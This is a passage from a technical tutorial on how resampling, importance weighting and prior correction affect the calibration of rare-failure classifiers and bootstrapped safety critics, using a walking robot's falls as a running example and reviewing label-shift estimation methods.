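Liu compared several corrections on five public datasets, using random forests and gradient boosting, and measured *expected calibration error* (ECE). ECE is the average gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in ten bins of predictions grouped by size, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Averaged over the datasets, ECE was 0.052 without resampling, 0.061 after SMOTE, 0.064 after copying and 0.186 after undersampling.

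Platt scaling reduced the ECE of the SMOTE models to 0.021, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.025. Both are better than the 0.052 of the models trained without resampling, but the improvement comes from recalibration, not SMOTE. Gradient boosting was poorly calibrated even without resampling, with an ECE of 0.082 against 0.023 for random forests, and recalibration corrects this too. A fair comparison would have recalibrated the models trained without resampling, which Liu did not do. Recalibration also took 30% of the training data, and the AUC of the SMOTE models fell from 0.867 to 0.848.

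Undersampling did the most damage on a dataset with 70 negative examples for every positive one, where it raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. The dataset has only 34 positives, so after Liu set some aside for testing, a balanced training set held about 50 examples. To find out whether the small size or the balancing caused the damage, Liu trained a random forest on another random subset with the same number of examples. Its ECE was 0.397, and Liu concluded that the damage came mainly from having so few examples.

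The control can't support that conclusion, because Liu balanced the second subset too. Both training sets had the same size and sampling ratio, so they would give the same result whichever cause was responsible. Balancing alone could produce an error this large. If 1.4% of examples are positive, a classifier that learns only the class shares of balanced data outputs 50% for every example and has an ECE of 0.486. A more informative test would be to divide the undersampled model's odds by 70 and measure the remaining error.

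In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, balancing the classes seems to have raised the general level of the predictions, while the small sample left by undersampling made them erratic. With a 1% event rate and 2,500 patients, undersampling left about 50 training examples. Refitting the intercept still removed the overall inflation, except in the one scenario where the model had no finite solution. But the AUC was lower than without undersampling, and for the penalized models the calibration slope varied widely from run to run.

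In Liu's gradient boosting models, prior correction did not repair the miscalibration caused by SMOTE. It changed their ECE from 0.090 to 0.096, which is not a significant difference, while isotonic regression reduced it to 0.026. On adult, one of the five datasets, prior correction more than doubled the ECE, from 0.035 to 0.082.

Synthetic examples change what the rare class looks like, and the intensive-care row of the table suggests how this makes the formula fail. A synthetic patient can have impossible values, such as 2.4 pregnancies, and decision trees can split such patients off from the real ones. The predictions for real patients then rise by much less than the factor r, so dividing by r overcorrects them. Consistent with this, SMOTE raised the average ECE of the two models on the adult data only from 0.022 to 0.024 before correction.

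### Importance weights in deep networks

Another problem with importance weights is that their effect can fade during the training of deep networks, which can often fit every training example perfectly. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to that number.

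The networks became very similar. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine random starting points for each of 17 differently weighted models. For an average test image, 82% of the 17 then agreed on the label. Among models that differed only in their starting point, 78% agreed.

The explanation lies in the shape of the loss. Suppose a network gives a recorded fall a large logit z. Its loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), which is very close to e^(−z). Giving that fall a weight w changes the loss to

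w × e^(−z) = e^(−(z − log w)),

so the weight acts like a fixed shift of log w in the logit. If the network can separate the falls from the uneventful crossings, it can always reduce the loss further by making all its logits larger. The logits therefore keep growing while the shift stays the same. For the balanced robot data, the importance weights differ by a factor of 999, which is a shift of 6.9. This matters a great deal when typical logits are around 5, and very little when they are around 100.

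Earlier theory had reached the same result for simple cases. Soudry and colleagues had proved that when a linear classifier is trained by gradient descent on data it can separate, it approaches the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. That boundary depends on where the examples are, not on how many there are or how heavily each is weighted in training. Byrd and Lipton's experiments indicate that something similar holds for nonlinear networks.

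Byrd and Lipton also flipped 5% of the training labels at random, because a picture of a cat is always a picture of a cat and so might leave the weights no probability to correct. The weights still had little effect because the network memorized the flipped labels. A network could likewise memorize which of a robot's stumbles ended in falls, because no two recordings are exactly alike, even when similar stumbles end differently.

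Unlike weighting, discarding data had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed many of the images of one class, the network kept favouring the other class, and importance weights did not correct this. A network trained on an undersampled set may therefore stay biased after the weights meant to correct it have stopped working. Byrd and Lipton measured which labels the networks chose, not how accurate the probabilities were, but many borderline images should have changed labels if the weights had shifted every logit by the right amount.

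Later work has mostly confirmed and explained the effect. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained it formally using gradient descent's tendency to favour wide margins. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of the experiments with consistent results. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), when training stops after a finite number of steps, the weights can still influence how well the network generalizes, by affecting the margin and bringing the training data closer to the target data.

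An L2 penalty, which discourages large network parameters, can keep importance weights effective because it stops the logits from growing without limit. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, it restored some of the weights' effect. Engineers choose the penalty's strength to prevent overfitting, but it also determines how much of that effect remains. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, also helped, for reasons Byrd and Lipton could not determine. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not limit the logits and did not help.

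Early stopping has the same drawback, since the correction then depends on the number of training steps. But people already stop training some networks early. Byrd and Lipton adapted the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases, which normally takes three or four passes through the data. With the more extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs that BERT labelled as paraphrases took more than 100 passes to settle.

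Logit adjustment adds log r to the logit inside the loss instead of using weights, but the two methods are nearly the same for an example that the network already fits well. The loss on a fall becomes approximately e^(−(z + 6.9)), which is e^(−z) with a weight of 1/999. If the network goes on to separate the data and its logits keep growing, the effect of this shift will fade as well.

Intharah and colleagues describe another approach in image recognition, which trains the network at natural class frequencies and rebalances only its final layer or the last stage of training. The papers that proposed this method report better results than with rebalancing from the start. However, their goal was to classify rare categories correctly, and networks trained on very uneven classes tend to be overconfident even with this method.

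Recalibrating on held-out data is probably the most dependable correction for a deep network, because Platt scaling has only two parameters and can't memorize thousands of crossings.

Not every neural network memorizes its training data. The one in the table predicted diabetes from survey answers given by 253,680 people, many of whom must have given similar answers but had different outcomes. Undersampling raised its logits by 1.83 and copying raised them by 1.71, both close to the expected 1.82. The formula probably works for networks like this one. An engineer can check whether a network has memorized its data by comparing the training loss with the loss on held-out data. If the training loss is close to zero and the held-out loss isn't, weights will have little effect.

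### When resampling improves the ranking

Recalibration can repair inflated probabilities, so balancing would still be worthwhile if it helped a model rank cases. It does help some weaker learners. Intharah and colleagues cite a benchmark by Kovács on 104 datasets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of support vector machines from 0.857 to 0.900 and that of single decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881. The benchmark left out strong tree ensembles. In Intharah and colleagues' own comparison, which covered a wider range of models, SMOTE gave a higher AUC than no resampling 49.7% of the time, about what chance would give, and a higher area under the precision-recall curve only 34.3% of the time.

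SMOTE did much better on the G-mean, scoring higher in 83.5% of those comparisons. The G-mean is the square root of the product of the share of failures caught and the share of non-failures correctly cleared. But it depends on the decision threshold, which is usually 50%, and balancing has the same effect as lowering that threshold. A balanced model's output exceeds 50% when r × p / (1 − p) is greater than 1, or equivalently when the true risk p is greater than 1 / (1 + r). For the balanced robot data, that threshold on the true risk is 0.1%.

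In the ovarian tumour data, an unbalanced model with a threshold of 50% caught about 30% of the malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96% of the benign ones. Using a threshold of 1 / (1 + r), which is 19.2% in these data, on the unbalanced model, or 50% on the balanced ones, van den Goorbergh and colleagues caught 69% to 75% of the malignant tumours and cleared 74% to 78% of the benign ones. Changing the threshold gave the same benefit as balancing the data, without changing the model's probabilities. With random forests and gradient boosting, Intharah and colleagues found that tuning the threshold without resampling gave a G-mean about 0.04 higher than SMOTE did.

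Balancing does sometimes improve ranking. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues where 2% of patients had the event, every balancing method improved the ranking of support vector machines and random forests, although balancing made boosting worse. Andersen and colleagues found one clear gain among their ten tasks, in a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million measurements, 1.85% of them low. Undersampling raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. They suggest that with so much data, discarding most of the normal measurements lets the trees split on patterns they would otherwise miss. However, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.19, and the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118.

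Some researchers accept poor calibration in return for catching more cases. *Implications of resampling data* reports that balancing increased the share of positive cases its models caught, and that the models overestimated risk. It argues that such models can still be useful if doctors only need to distinguish low-risk from high-risk patients. Adjusting the decision threshold of the unbalanced model might have served the same purpose.

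Resampling is therefore most justified when the model is weak or when there is too much routine data to train on all of it. When there is too much data, an engineer can discard most of the uneventful crossings at random and divide the model's odds by r, because undersampling matches the formula more reliably than the other methods.

### Rarer events than the tests cover

Robot failures are far rarer than the events in these studies. The lowest event rates were 1% in van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, 1.4% in Liu's datasets, 1.9% in Andersen and colleagues' clinical tasks and 2% in Carriero and colleagues' work. The walking robot falls in 0.1% of its crossings, or about once every 500,000 steps. Balancing individual steps would make r about 500,000 and raise the logits by 13, compared with 4.6 in the most extreme simulation.

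Van den Goorbergh and colleagues expect the inflation to persist at lower event rates, and the formula's derivation, which holds for any rate, supports this. Having few recorded failures is a more serious limit than the imbalance. A log of 100,000 crossings contains about 100 falls, three times as many positive examples as Liu's most imbalanced dataset, but a log of 1,000 crossings contains about one.

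Whether an ECE is small also depends on how rare positives are. An ECE of 0.021 is good when about a quarter of cases are positive. If the true rate is 0.1%, a model with the same ECE could predict an average risk 22 times the true rate, while a model that always predicted zero would have an ECE of only 0.001. Liu's best result on the dataset with 70 negatives per positive was 0.004, nearly a third of the base rate.

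Testing at the robot's failure rate would also take much longer. At a 1% event rate, each test set of 100,000 simulated patients contained about 1,000 events. The robot would have to cross the hall a million times to record 1,000 falls, which would take about 116 days of continuous walking at ten seconds per crossing.

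## Estimating the true failure rate that the correction needs

Recording enough falls takes so long that an engineer often has to correct the robot's probabilities using only a rough estimate of how often it falls. An error in that estimate changes r, and therefore every corrected probability.

If the true failure rate is 0.1% but the engineer assumes 1%, the correction for a classifier trained on balanced data divides the odds by 99 instead of 999. An output of 50% then becomes 1% when it should be 0.1%, and an output of 91% becomes 9% when it should be 1%. Small corrected risks are roughly proportional to the assumed rate, so they all come out about ten times too high. Large risks are overstated by a smaller factor because they can't exceed 100%. For example, an output of 99.1% becomes 53% instead of 10%. The AUC stays the same, so it can't be used to detect this mistake or the original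 inflation.

An engineer who built the balanced set from a log can calculate r without knowing the true failure rate, because r depends only on the fractions of falls and uneventful crossings the engineer kept. Dividing by r restores the failure rate in the log, which is enough if the robot still walks the same floor with the same policy. The log's rate doesn't apply if the engineer deliberately caused the falls, moved the robot to another building or trained it further.

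### Estimating the rate without labels

Labels can be expensive, for example when a doctor has to diagnose each patient or a person has to judge whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. Two well-known methods estimate the new failure rate from a classifier's outputs on unlabelled data. Both assume prior shift, meaning that only the proportions of the two outcomes can have changed.

Saerens and colleagues use expectation-maximization (EM), an algorithm that alternates between guessing hidden labels and updating an estimate based on the guesses. It needs the share m of falls in the training set and the classifier's output q_i for each of N new crossings. The engineer starts with an estimate π of the true rate, usually m, and repeats two steps. The expectation step corrects each output as if π were right:

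p_i = q_i(π / m) / [q_i(π / m) + (1 − q_i)(1 − π) / (1 − m)].

The maximization step replaces π with the average of the corrected probabilities:

π ← (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N) / N.

Sipka and colleagues explain that the estimate converges to the failure rate that makes the unlabelled data most likely. When the correction uses this rate, the corrected failure probabilities for those data average to the same rate.

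For example, suppose the robot now falls in 1% of its crossings. The classifier has learned from balanced data that a warning sign appears in 90% of falls and 1% of uneventful crossings, so it outputs 98.9% when the sign appears and 9.2% when it doesn't. In the new data, the sign appears in 1.89% of crossings. Starting from 50%, the estimate drops to 10.9% after one round, then to 2.9%, 1.7%, 1.3% and 1.2%, and it approaches 1% with more rounds.

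EM relies on the classifier's outputs being accurate. When failures are rare, errors too small for most engineers to notice in a table of outputs can change the estimated failure rate a lot. If the classifier gave 97.8% instead of 98.9% when the sign appeared, the estimate would shrink to zero. If it gave 99.5%, the estimate would be 1.6%.

The other method, *black-box shift estimation*, avoids this problem by using only the classifier's decisions. The engineer picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every crossing above it. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of falls that it flags, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of uneventful crossings that it flags. Under prior shift, neither rate changes when falls become more or less common. Flagged crossings therefore make up this share of the new data:

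flagged rate = TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π).

Solving for the true failure rate gives

π = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The engineer measures the TPR and FPR on old labelled data and the flagged rate on new unlabelled data. In the EM example, the estimate is (0.0189 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.01, which equals the true failure rate.

With more than two outcomes, a *confusion matrix* replaces the TPR and FPR. It holds the probability of each prediction for each true class, and the engineer inverts it to solve a system of equations. Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the data grow, even if the classifier is biased or uncalibrated. The matrix must be invertible, which for two classes means that the TPR and FPR must differ. Epidemiologists had used a similar estimator as early as 1966.

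### Why rare failures defeat black-box estimation

The numerator of the formula is the flagged rate minus the FPR. When failures are rare, these two rates are nearly equal, so a small error in the FPR can be larger than the difference between them.

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.0001, the TPR is 0.9 and the FPR is 0.01. The flagged rate is then 0.00009 + 0.009999 = 0.010089. An engineer who knows the FPR only to within 0.001 might use 0.009 or 0.011. Using 0.009 gives an estimated failure rate of 0.00122, and using 0.011 gives −0.00102, which is impossible. Both estimates are off by about eleven times the true rate.

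Measuring the FPR to within 0.001 (one standard error) takes about 10,000 labelled uneventful crossings. Estimating the failure rate to within a tenth of its value would take about 125 million. Counting falls directly would be just as precise after about a million crossings. A stricter threshold helps, because a low FPR matters far more here than a high TPR. If the classifier caught only 30% of falls but flagged just one uneventful crossing in 100,000, about 1.1 million labelled crossings would be enough.

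Black-box estimation is therefore a poor choice for a robot's falls, which are easy to detect automatically, so the engineer can simply count them. The method is more useful when a person has to judge each outcome, but rare outcomes cause the same problem there. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to label a sample every day and estimate the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. If the true share is 0.1%, the model's FPR is 0.1% and it catches 90% of violations, the measured share is 90% too high. Missed violations can lower the measured share by at most 100%, but the relative error from false positives grows without limit as violations become rarer. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues check many items that don't break the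 rules, and they apply the correction only when the FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured share.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, similarly warns that when about one report in a thousand is a true case, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity (1 − FPR) is nearly perfect. The formula also fails when the classifier flags nothing, because the result is zero or negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) ran into this problem with a language model that checked the work of automated transaction agents, and concluded that only independent human labels could bound the true rate.

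The formula can give negative estimates even when failures aren't rare. In an example from Sipka and colleagues, a classifier is right 80% of the time on each of two classes. If it assigns every new example to the first class, the formula gives shares of 4/3 and −1/3. Some researchers replace negative values with zero, which is dangerous for a safety system because prior correction with a rate of zero turns every risk below 100% into zero. Sipka and colleagues instead find the most likely shares among the possible ones, although a share can still be zero. Ziegler and Czyż (2023), in *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators*, calculate a probability distribution over the possible shares, which shows the engineer how uncertain the estimate is.

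### What recent estimators add

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to reduce or measure this uncertainty. Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, lets similar classes share data, so the estimate for buses can draw on the estimate for cars. In a test with 100 image classes, the total absolute error of the estimated shares was 0.22, compared with 0.71 for the best existing method tested. A classifier that only separates falls from uneventful crossings has no similar classes to draw on, but one that distinguished several kinds of fall might.

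In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) start by counting the predicted labels of the images the classifier is most sure about. They use this count to correct the predictions for the remaining images one at a time, from most to least certain, and update it after each. Their method uses only the top label for each image, so the classifier's calibration can be less exact than EM requires.

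They also measured how much EM depends on calibration, using ten classes of images under an extreme shift. They scored each method by the mean squared error of its estimated class weights (each class's new share divided by its old one). Calibrating the classifier reduced EM's error from 0.0141 to 0.0009. It reduced the error only from 0.0053 to 0.0041 for a regularized form of black-box estimation, which limits how far the estimated weights can stray.

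*From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) calculates the range of class weights consistent with the uncertainty in the measured rates. For the robot with a failure rate of 0.0001, such a range would run from zero to about 12 times the true rate. This would show the engineer that the estimate is unreliable, but it wouldn't supply a better one.

None of these experiments measures how accurately a method estimates a rate near 0.0001. In Kimura's test with 100 classes, the rarest class made up about 0.15% of the images, and the score added up the errors of all classes. The smallest error Zhang and colleagues report corresponds to a typical error of about 0.0015 in a class's share, which is 15 times a failure rate of 0.0001. Their error on nearly absent classes may be smaller, but their score combines the errors of all classes.

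Li and colleagues come closest. Many of their simulated classes have shares near zero, and they also use real street photographs from Singapore and Boston. People on small personal vehicles such as scooters account for 389 of 95,512 objects in Singapore and 1 of 52,563 in Boston. But they measure the width of the ranges and how often a set of predicted labels contains the right one, and a class that appears once has almost no effect on the second measure.

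### When the policy changes

An agent's failure rate changes because the agent learns, whereas a disease's prevalence changes with the season. As the robot's policy improves, it falls less often and for different reasons. Old falls in the replay buffer then give the wrong failure rate and a wrong picture of what failures look like. The change in what failures look like breaks the prior-shift assumption.

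Suppose the robot has two kinds of fall. In 800 of every 100,000 crossings, a foot slides sideways during the first second, and under the old policy 80 of these crossings end in a fall. In another 200, a knee sags, and 20 of those end in a fall. The true risk of a fall is 10% after either sign, and the overall failure rate is 0.1%. The engineer then trains a new policy that recovers from every slide but still falls in 10% of the crossings where a knee sags. Slides and sagging knees are as common as before, but the failure rate drops to 0.02%.

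A classifier trained on balanced data from the old policy outputs 99.1% for both signs. The table shows the corrected risks using the old failure rate (r = 999) and the new one (r = 4,999).

| Sign in the first second | Crossings per 100,000 | True risk, old policy | True risk, new policy | Corrected with the old rate | Corrected with the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot slides | 800 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 2.2% |
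| Knee sags | 200 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2.2% |
| Neither | 99,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Updating the rate makes the average risk roughly correct, with about 22 predicted falls per 100,000 crossings compared with 20 actual falls. But the predicted risk for a sagging knee, which was right before the update, is now almost five times too low, and the predicted risk for a slide is still too high. Knee failures used to cause a fifth of all falls and now cause all of them, so no single value of r can correct both risks.

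EM and black-box estimation would not find the new rate, because the classifier's outputs depend on the first second of each crossing, and the first seconds look the same as before. With a threshold that flags both signs, the old data give a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 900 / 99,900, or 0.9%. The flagged rate is still 1%, so the formula returns the old failure rate of 0.1%. No method that uses only these unlabelled inputs can detect that the robot has learned to recover from a slide.

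More data would not help either. Li and colleagues simulated new data in which the examples within each class were more spread out than in the old data. They built sets of predicted labels meant to contain the correct label 90% of the time. Even with the correct class weights, the sets contained it only about 87% of the time, whether the samples had 50 examples or 100,000.

In this example, the engineer can correct the estimates by treating slips and knee failures as separate outcomes, each with its own sampling ratio. The new rate of falls from slips is zero, so the corrected risk for a slide is zero, and the risk for a sagging knee returns to 10%. This requires labeling the cause of every fall and estimating each rate separately. It also assumes that the engineer has thought of the right causes.

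Failures in earlier versions of a system can help find failures in the latest one. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) trains a failure predictor on data from earlier, less robust versions of an agent, which fail more often, and uses it to choose the conditions for testing the latest version. This method found failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer samples in the paper's two sets of experiments. A rough ranking of conditions by risk is enough for this kind of search, so it can tolerate inflated probabilities, but estimating the failure rate is harder. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses earlier and later versions of a language model to estimate how often the current one fails. With the same number of labels, direct sampling found no failures in most of the paper's test cases. But where the other versions' outputs overlapped little with the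 current model's, estimates based on importance weights were far too low, or far too high when a single rare failure dominated the result.

### Keeping the rate up to date

The simplest method is to count falls in recent on-policy data, meaning crossings by the current policy. This needs no assumption about what failures look like, but falls are rare. In 10,000 crossings, the new policy would fall about twice, and there is roughly a one in seven chance that it would not fall at all. An engineer who sees no falls should not set the rate to zero. A cautious alternative is the 95% upper limit, about 3 divided by the number of crossings, or 0.03% here. A longer window gives a steadier count but may include crossings by older policies.

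The examples in a buffer that stores only failures get older as the policy improves, because new failures become rarer. If the buffer holds 1,000 falls and each new fall replaces the oldest, renewing the whole buffer takes a million crossings at a failure rate of 0.1% and five million at 0.02%. Deleting the old falls would leave the classifier with few examples to learn from. In a simulator, the engineer can instead restart the new policy from the stored states and record whether it still falls.

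A separate calibration set, sampled naturally and kept out of training, takes more work to collect, but recalibrating on it corrects overconfidence as well as the failure rate. The engineer has to freeze the policy while recording the set, and the set goes out of date when the policy changes. Recalibration can't separate slides from sagging knees, because the classifier gives both the same score. Separating them requires retraining the classifier on newer outcomes or splitting the falls by cause.

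Importance weights let engineers include more failures in such a set without biasing the estimated rate. Pinterest samples content more often if a model rates it as risky, then applies the weights. Dobi and colleagues report that this found 6 to 11 times more violations than sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels. Favouring risky items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, their most aggressive setting made violations 20% of the sample, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times wider than with a moderate setting because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate. A robotics team could use the same method in simulation by starting more crossings on wet floors and giving those crossings less weight afterwards.

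Whichever data they use, engineers have to repeat the estimate as the policy changes. Hu (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, adapts EM to update class shares as unlabelled data arrive, and finds that faster convergence makes the estimates less accurate. Because this method uses unlabelled data and assumes prior shift, it would also miss the robot's improvement on slides. Pinterest instead sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, and can pool the daily estimates into weekly ones when violations are very rare.

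For the robot, it is probably best to re-estimate the failure rate after each major policy update and, between updates, to compare predicted and observed falls separately for each warning sign. In 5,000 crossings, the old policy would fall about five times and the new one about once, which is weak evidence of a change. But those crossings contain about 40 slides, and if each slide still had a 10% chance of ending in a fall, the chance of seeing no falls among them would be only 1.5%. The engineer could therefore tell that the estimate for slides was out of date long before measuring the new failure rate accurately.

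## What oversampling does to values learned by bootstrapping

Dividing the odds by r works for a classifier because its training labels are recorded outcomes, such as whether the robot fell. Many safety critics learn from bootstrapped targets instead, so an error in the estimate for one state spreads to the states that lead to it. Whether prior correction still works depends on whether the engineer oversampled particular state-action pairs, the dangerous outcomes of those pairs, or whole episodes that ended in a fall.

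Suppose the robot's foot catches on a cable. Its body then tilts with probability 0.1. From a tilt, a knee buckles with probability 0.1, and from a buckled knee the robot falls with probability 0.1. At every stage it otherwise recovers and finishes the crossing. As before, the critic's reward is 1 for a fall and 0 for everything else, with no discount. The true value of each state is therefore its failure probability, which is 0.1 for a buckled knee, 0.01 for a tilt and 0.001 for a caught foot.

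### Oversampling state-action pairs

Suppose the engineer replays transitions that start from a buckled knee 1,000 times as often as they occur, but one in ten of them still ends in a fall. If the critic is a table with a separate entry for each state, the extra replay does not bias it. The average TD error for a buckled knee is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 − V, which is zero at V = 0.1 however often the entry is updated, and more updates only get it there sooner. The estimate for a tilt then builds on an accurate estimate for a buckled knee, and the estimate for a caught foot builds on an accurate estimate for a tilt.

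Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, separate two effects of unequal replay. It changes how often training uses a state-action pair, and it can also change which of that pair's recorded outcomes training uses. Only the second effect changes the average target for that pair. They add that drawing evenly from the recorded outcomes recovers the frequencies in the buffer, which match those in the world only if the buffer is representative. If the buffer holds ten buckled knees and no fall, the estimated probability of a fall is zero, however often those examples are replayed.

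A linear model or neural network doesn't store a separate value for each state, so it may have to compromise between states, and oversampling changes the compromise. Suppose the robot falls in 1% of its stumbles on dry tiles and 10% on wet ones, and nine in ten stumbles happen on dry tiles. For a critic that can't distinguish the two floors, the best estimate is the average, 1.9%. If the engineer replays stumbles on wet tiles until they make up half the data, the best estimate becomes 5.5%. The data still has the true fall rate for each floor, but the estimate is almost three times too high. Dividing the odds by 9, the factor by which the engineer favoured wet tiles, would give 0.6%, which is about three times too low.

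Changing how the model trades off errors between states can also be useful. *Selective Credit Assignment* (2022), a paper on choosing which states to learn about, gives an example with three states and a model that has only two weights. Weighting the states equally leaves errors, but ignoring one state lets the model get the other two exactly right. Similarly, an engineer who cares mostly about tilts and buckled knees could accept worse estimates for steady walking. The loss of accuracy is hard to predict when the model also bootstraps. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning by Bootstrapping the Covariate Shift* (2019) notes that no general bound exists on the quality of the solution that linear TD learning reaches when the data do not follow the policy's own distribution of states.

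### When reweighted states make learning diverge

Linear TD learning may also fail to reach any solution. A linear critic with one feature φ and one weight θ estimates V(s) = φ(s)θ and updates the weight by

θ ← θ + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]φ(s).

*TD Convergence* (2023) revisits a well-known example with two states, whose features are 1 and 2, and no rewards. In one version, the first state always leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. The feature could be the tilt, in degrees, of a robot that never falls. The true value of both states is zero, which the critic can represent exactly with θ = 0.

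Now suppose θ is slightly above zero and γ is 0.99. An update from the first state has a target of 0.99 × 2θ and an estimate of θ, so it pushes θ up by 0.98θ (times the learning rate). An update from the second state has a target of 0.99 × 2θ and an estimate of 2θ. The error is −0.02θ, which the feature doubles, so the update pushes θ down by 0.04θ. If the two states make up shares d₁ and d₂ of the updates, the net push is

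(0.98 d₁ − 0.04 d₂)θ.

A robot that follows its policy spends nearly all its time in the second state, so θ shrinks to zero. But if the first state makes up more than about 4% of the updates, θ grows without limit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an average update of 0.97θ, before multiplying by the learning rate, when the first state makes up 99% of the updates. With a learning rate of 0.1, 100 of these average updates would multiply θ by about 10,000.

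The estimates grow because both states share the weight θ. Each update from the first state raises its estimate towards the second state's, which is twice as high, but also raises the second state's estimate by twice as much. Updates from the second state would correct this if they happened often enough. If the second state's feature were smaller than the first's, θ would shrink however the updates were divided between the two states.

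Researchers call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the deadly triad. Unequal replay can make the data off-policy even if the current policy collected every transition. *Selective Credit Assignment* points out that TD learning on a policy's own data can diverge if the states are not weighted uniformly.

How often this happens in practice is less clear. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) calls the linear examples "typically contrived" and describes a variant of the two-state example in which a second learned weight lets the estimates rise sharply and then return to zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* cites later experiments in which neural networks also diverged, even after mild pretraining. Some safety critics, including the one in *Recovery RL*, pass their output through a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0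 and 1. But in the two-state example, an estimate that starts above about 0.5 could still settle near 0.99 for a robot that never falls.

### Oversampling dangerous outcomes at every step

Suppose the engineer instead draws the dangerous outcome of each step five times as readily as the safe one. If the buffer holds ten transitions from a buckled knee, one of which is a fall, the fall gets 5 of every 14 draws. The critic learns a fall probability of 5/14, or 0.357, as the inflation formula for classifiers predicts. The same happens one step earlier, where the critic learns that a tilt leads to a buckled knee with probability 0.357, and again for the caught foot. Bootstrapping multiplies the three inflated probabilities:

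0.357 × 0.357 × 0.357 = 0.0456.

The estimate for a caught foot is about 46 times too high, even though r is only 5. None of the works cited here gives this calculation, which just applies the classifier formula once per step.

| State | True failure probability | Learned value | Rise in the odds | After dividing the odds by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckled knee | 0.1 | 0.357 | 5 times | 0.1 |
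| Tilt | 0.01 | 0.128 | 14.5 times | 0.028 |
| Caught foot | 0.001 | 0.0456 | 47.7 times | 0.0095 |

Prior correction is exact for the buckled knee, which is one step from the fall, and leaves the caught foot's risk 9.5 times too high. Dividing by 5 once for each step, or 125 in all, gives 0.00038, which is too low. In general, a chain of n such steps with probability p has a learned value of

[rp / (1 + (r − 1)p)]ⁿ,

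which is close to rⁿ times the truth if p is small. The right divisor depends on how many dangerous steps remain, and a critic for a real robot has no label for that.

The inflation compounds only when there are several oversampled outcomes on the way to a failure. Suppose the robot's 0.1% risk of falling came from a constant risk of two in a million at each of its 500 steps. Every fall would then involve only one oversampled outcome. With r = 5, the critic learns a risk of 0.5% for the whole crossing, and dividing the odds by 5 restores 0.1% almost exactly. With r = 999, it learns 63%, and dividing the odds by 999 gives 0.17%. The corrected risk is still too high because the critic also underestimates the chance of getting through the other steps, and these small errors add up over 500 steps.

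Prioritized replay can oversample dangerous outcomes without the engineer intending it, because it favours surprising transitions and dangerous outcomes are usually surprising. Importance weights can correct the error by restoring the natural probabilities at each step, before the next estimate builds on them.

### Oversampling whole episodes

The engineer can also oversample whole episodes instead of individual steps, drawing each episode that ended in a fall five times as often as each one that didn't. The table follows 1,000 caught feet, one of which leads to a fall. That episode now counts five times, so it adds four to every row.

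| Stage reached | Natural count | Count with the fall drawn 5 times | Natural chance of the next stage | Chance in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught foot | 1,000 | 1,004 | 0.1 | 0.104 |
| Tilt | 100 | 104 | 0.1 | 0.135 |
| Buckled knee | 10 | 14 | 0.1 | 0.357 |
| Fall | 1 | 5 | | |

The last step is as distorted as before, but the earlier ones are much closer to the truth, because most robots that tilt recover and their episodes get no extra draws. When the critic multiplies the three probabilities, the intermediate counts cancel:

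(104 / 1,004) × (14 / 104) × (5 / 14) = 5 / 1,004 = 0.00498.

The odds are 5 to 999. Dividing them by 5 gives 1 to 999, which is the true risk of 0.001.

The cancellation works for any chain of states, not only for this one. Let h(s) be the true failure probability from state s. An episode passing through s has weight r with probability h(s) and weight 1 otherwise, so its average weight is

g(s) = 1 + (r − 1)h(s).

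If P(s′ | s) is the natural probability of moving from s to s′, the training data contain that move with probability

P(s′ | s) × g(s′) / g(s).

In *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling*, Rose, Mair and Garrahan (2020) derive this kind of formula for physical systems whose interesting behaviour is very rare. Their formula covers any weight that is a product of one factor per step. This includes drawing failing episodes r times as often, where the factor is r for the step into a fall and 1 for every other step.

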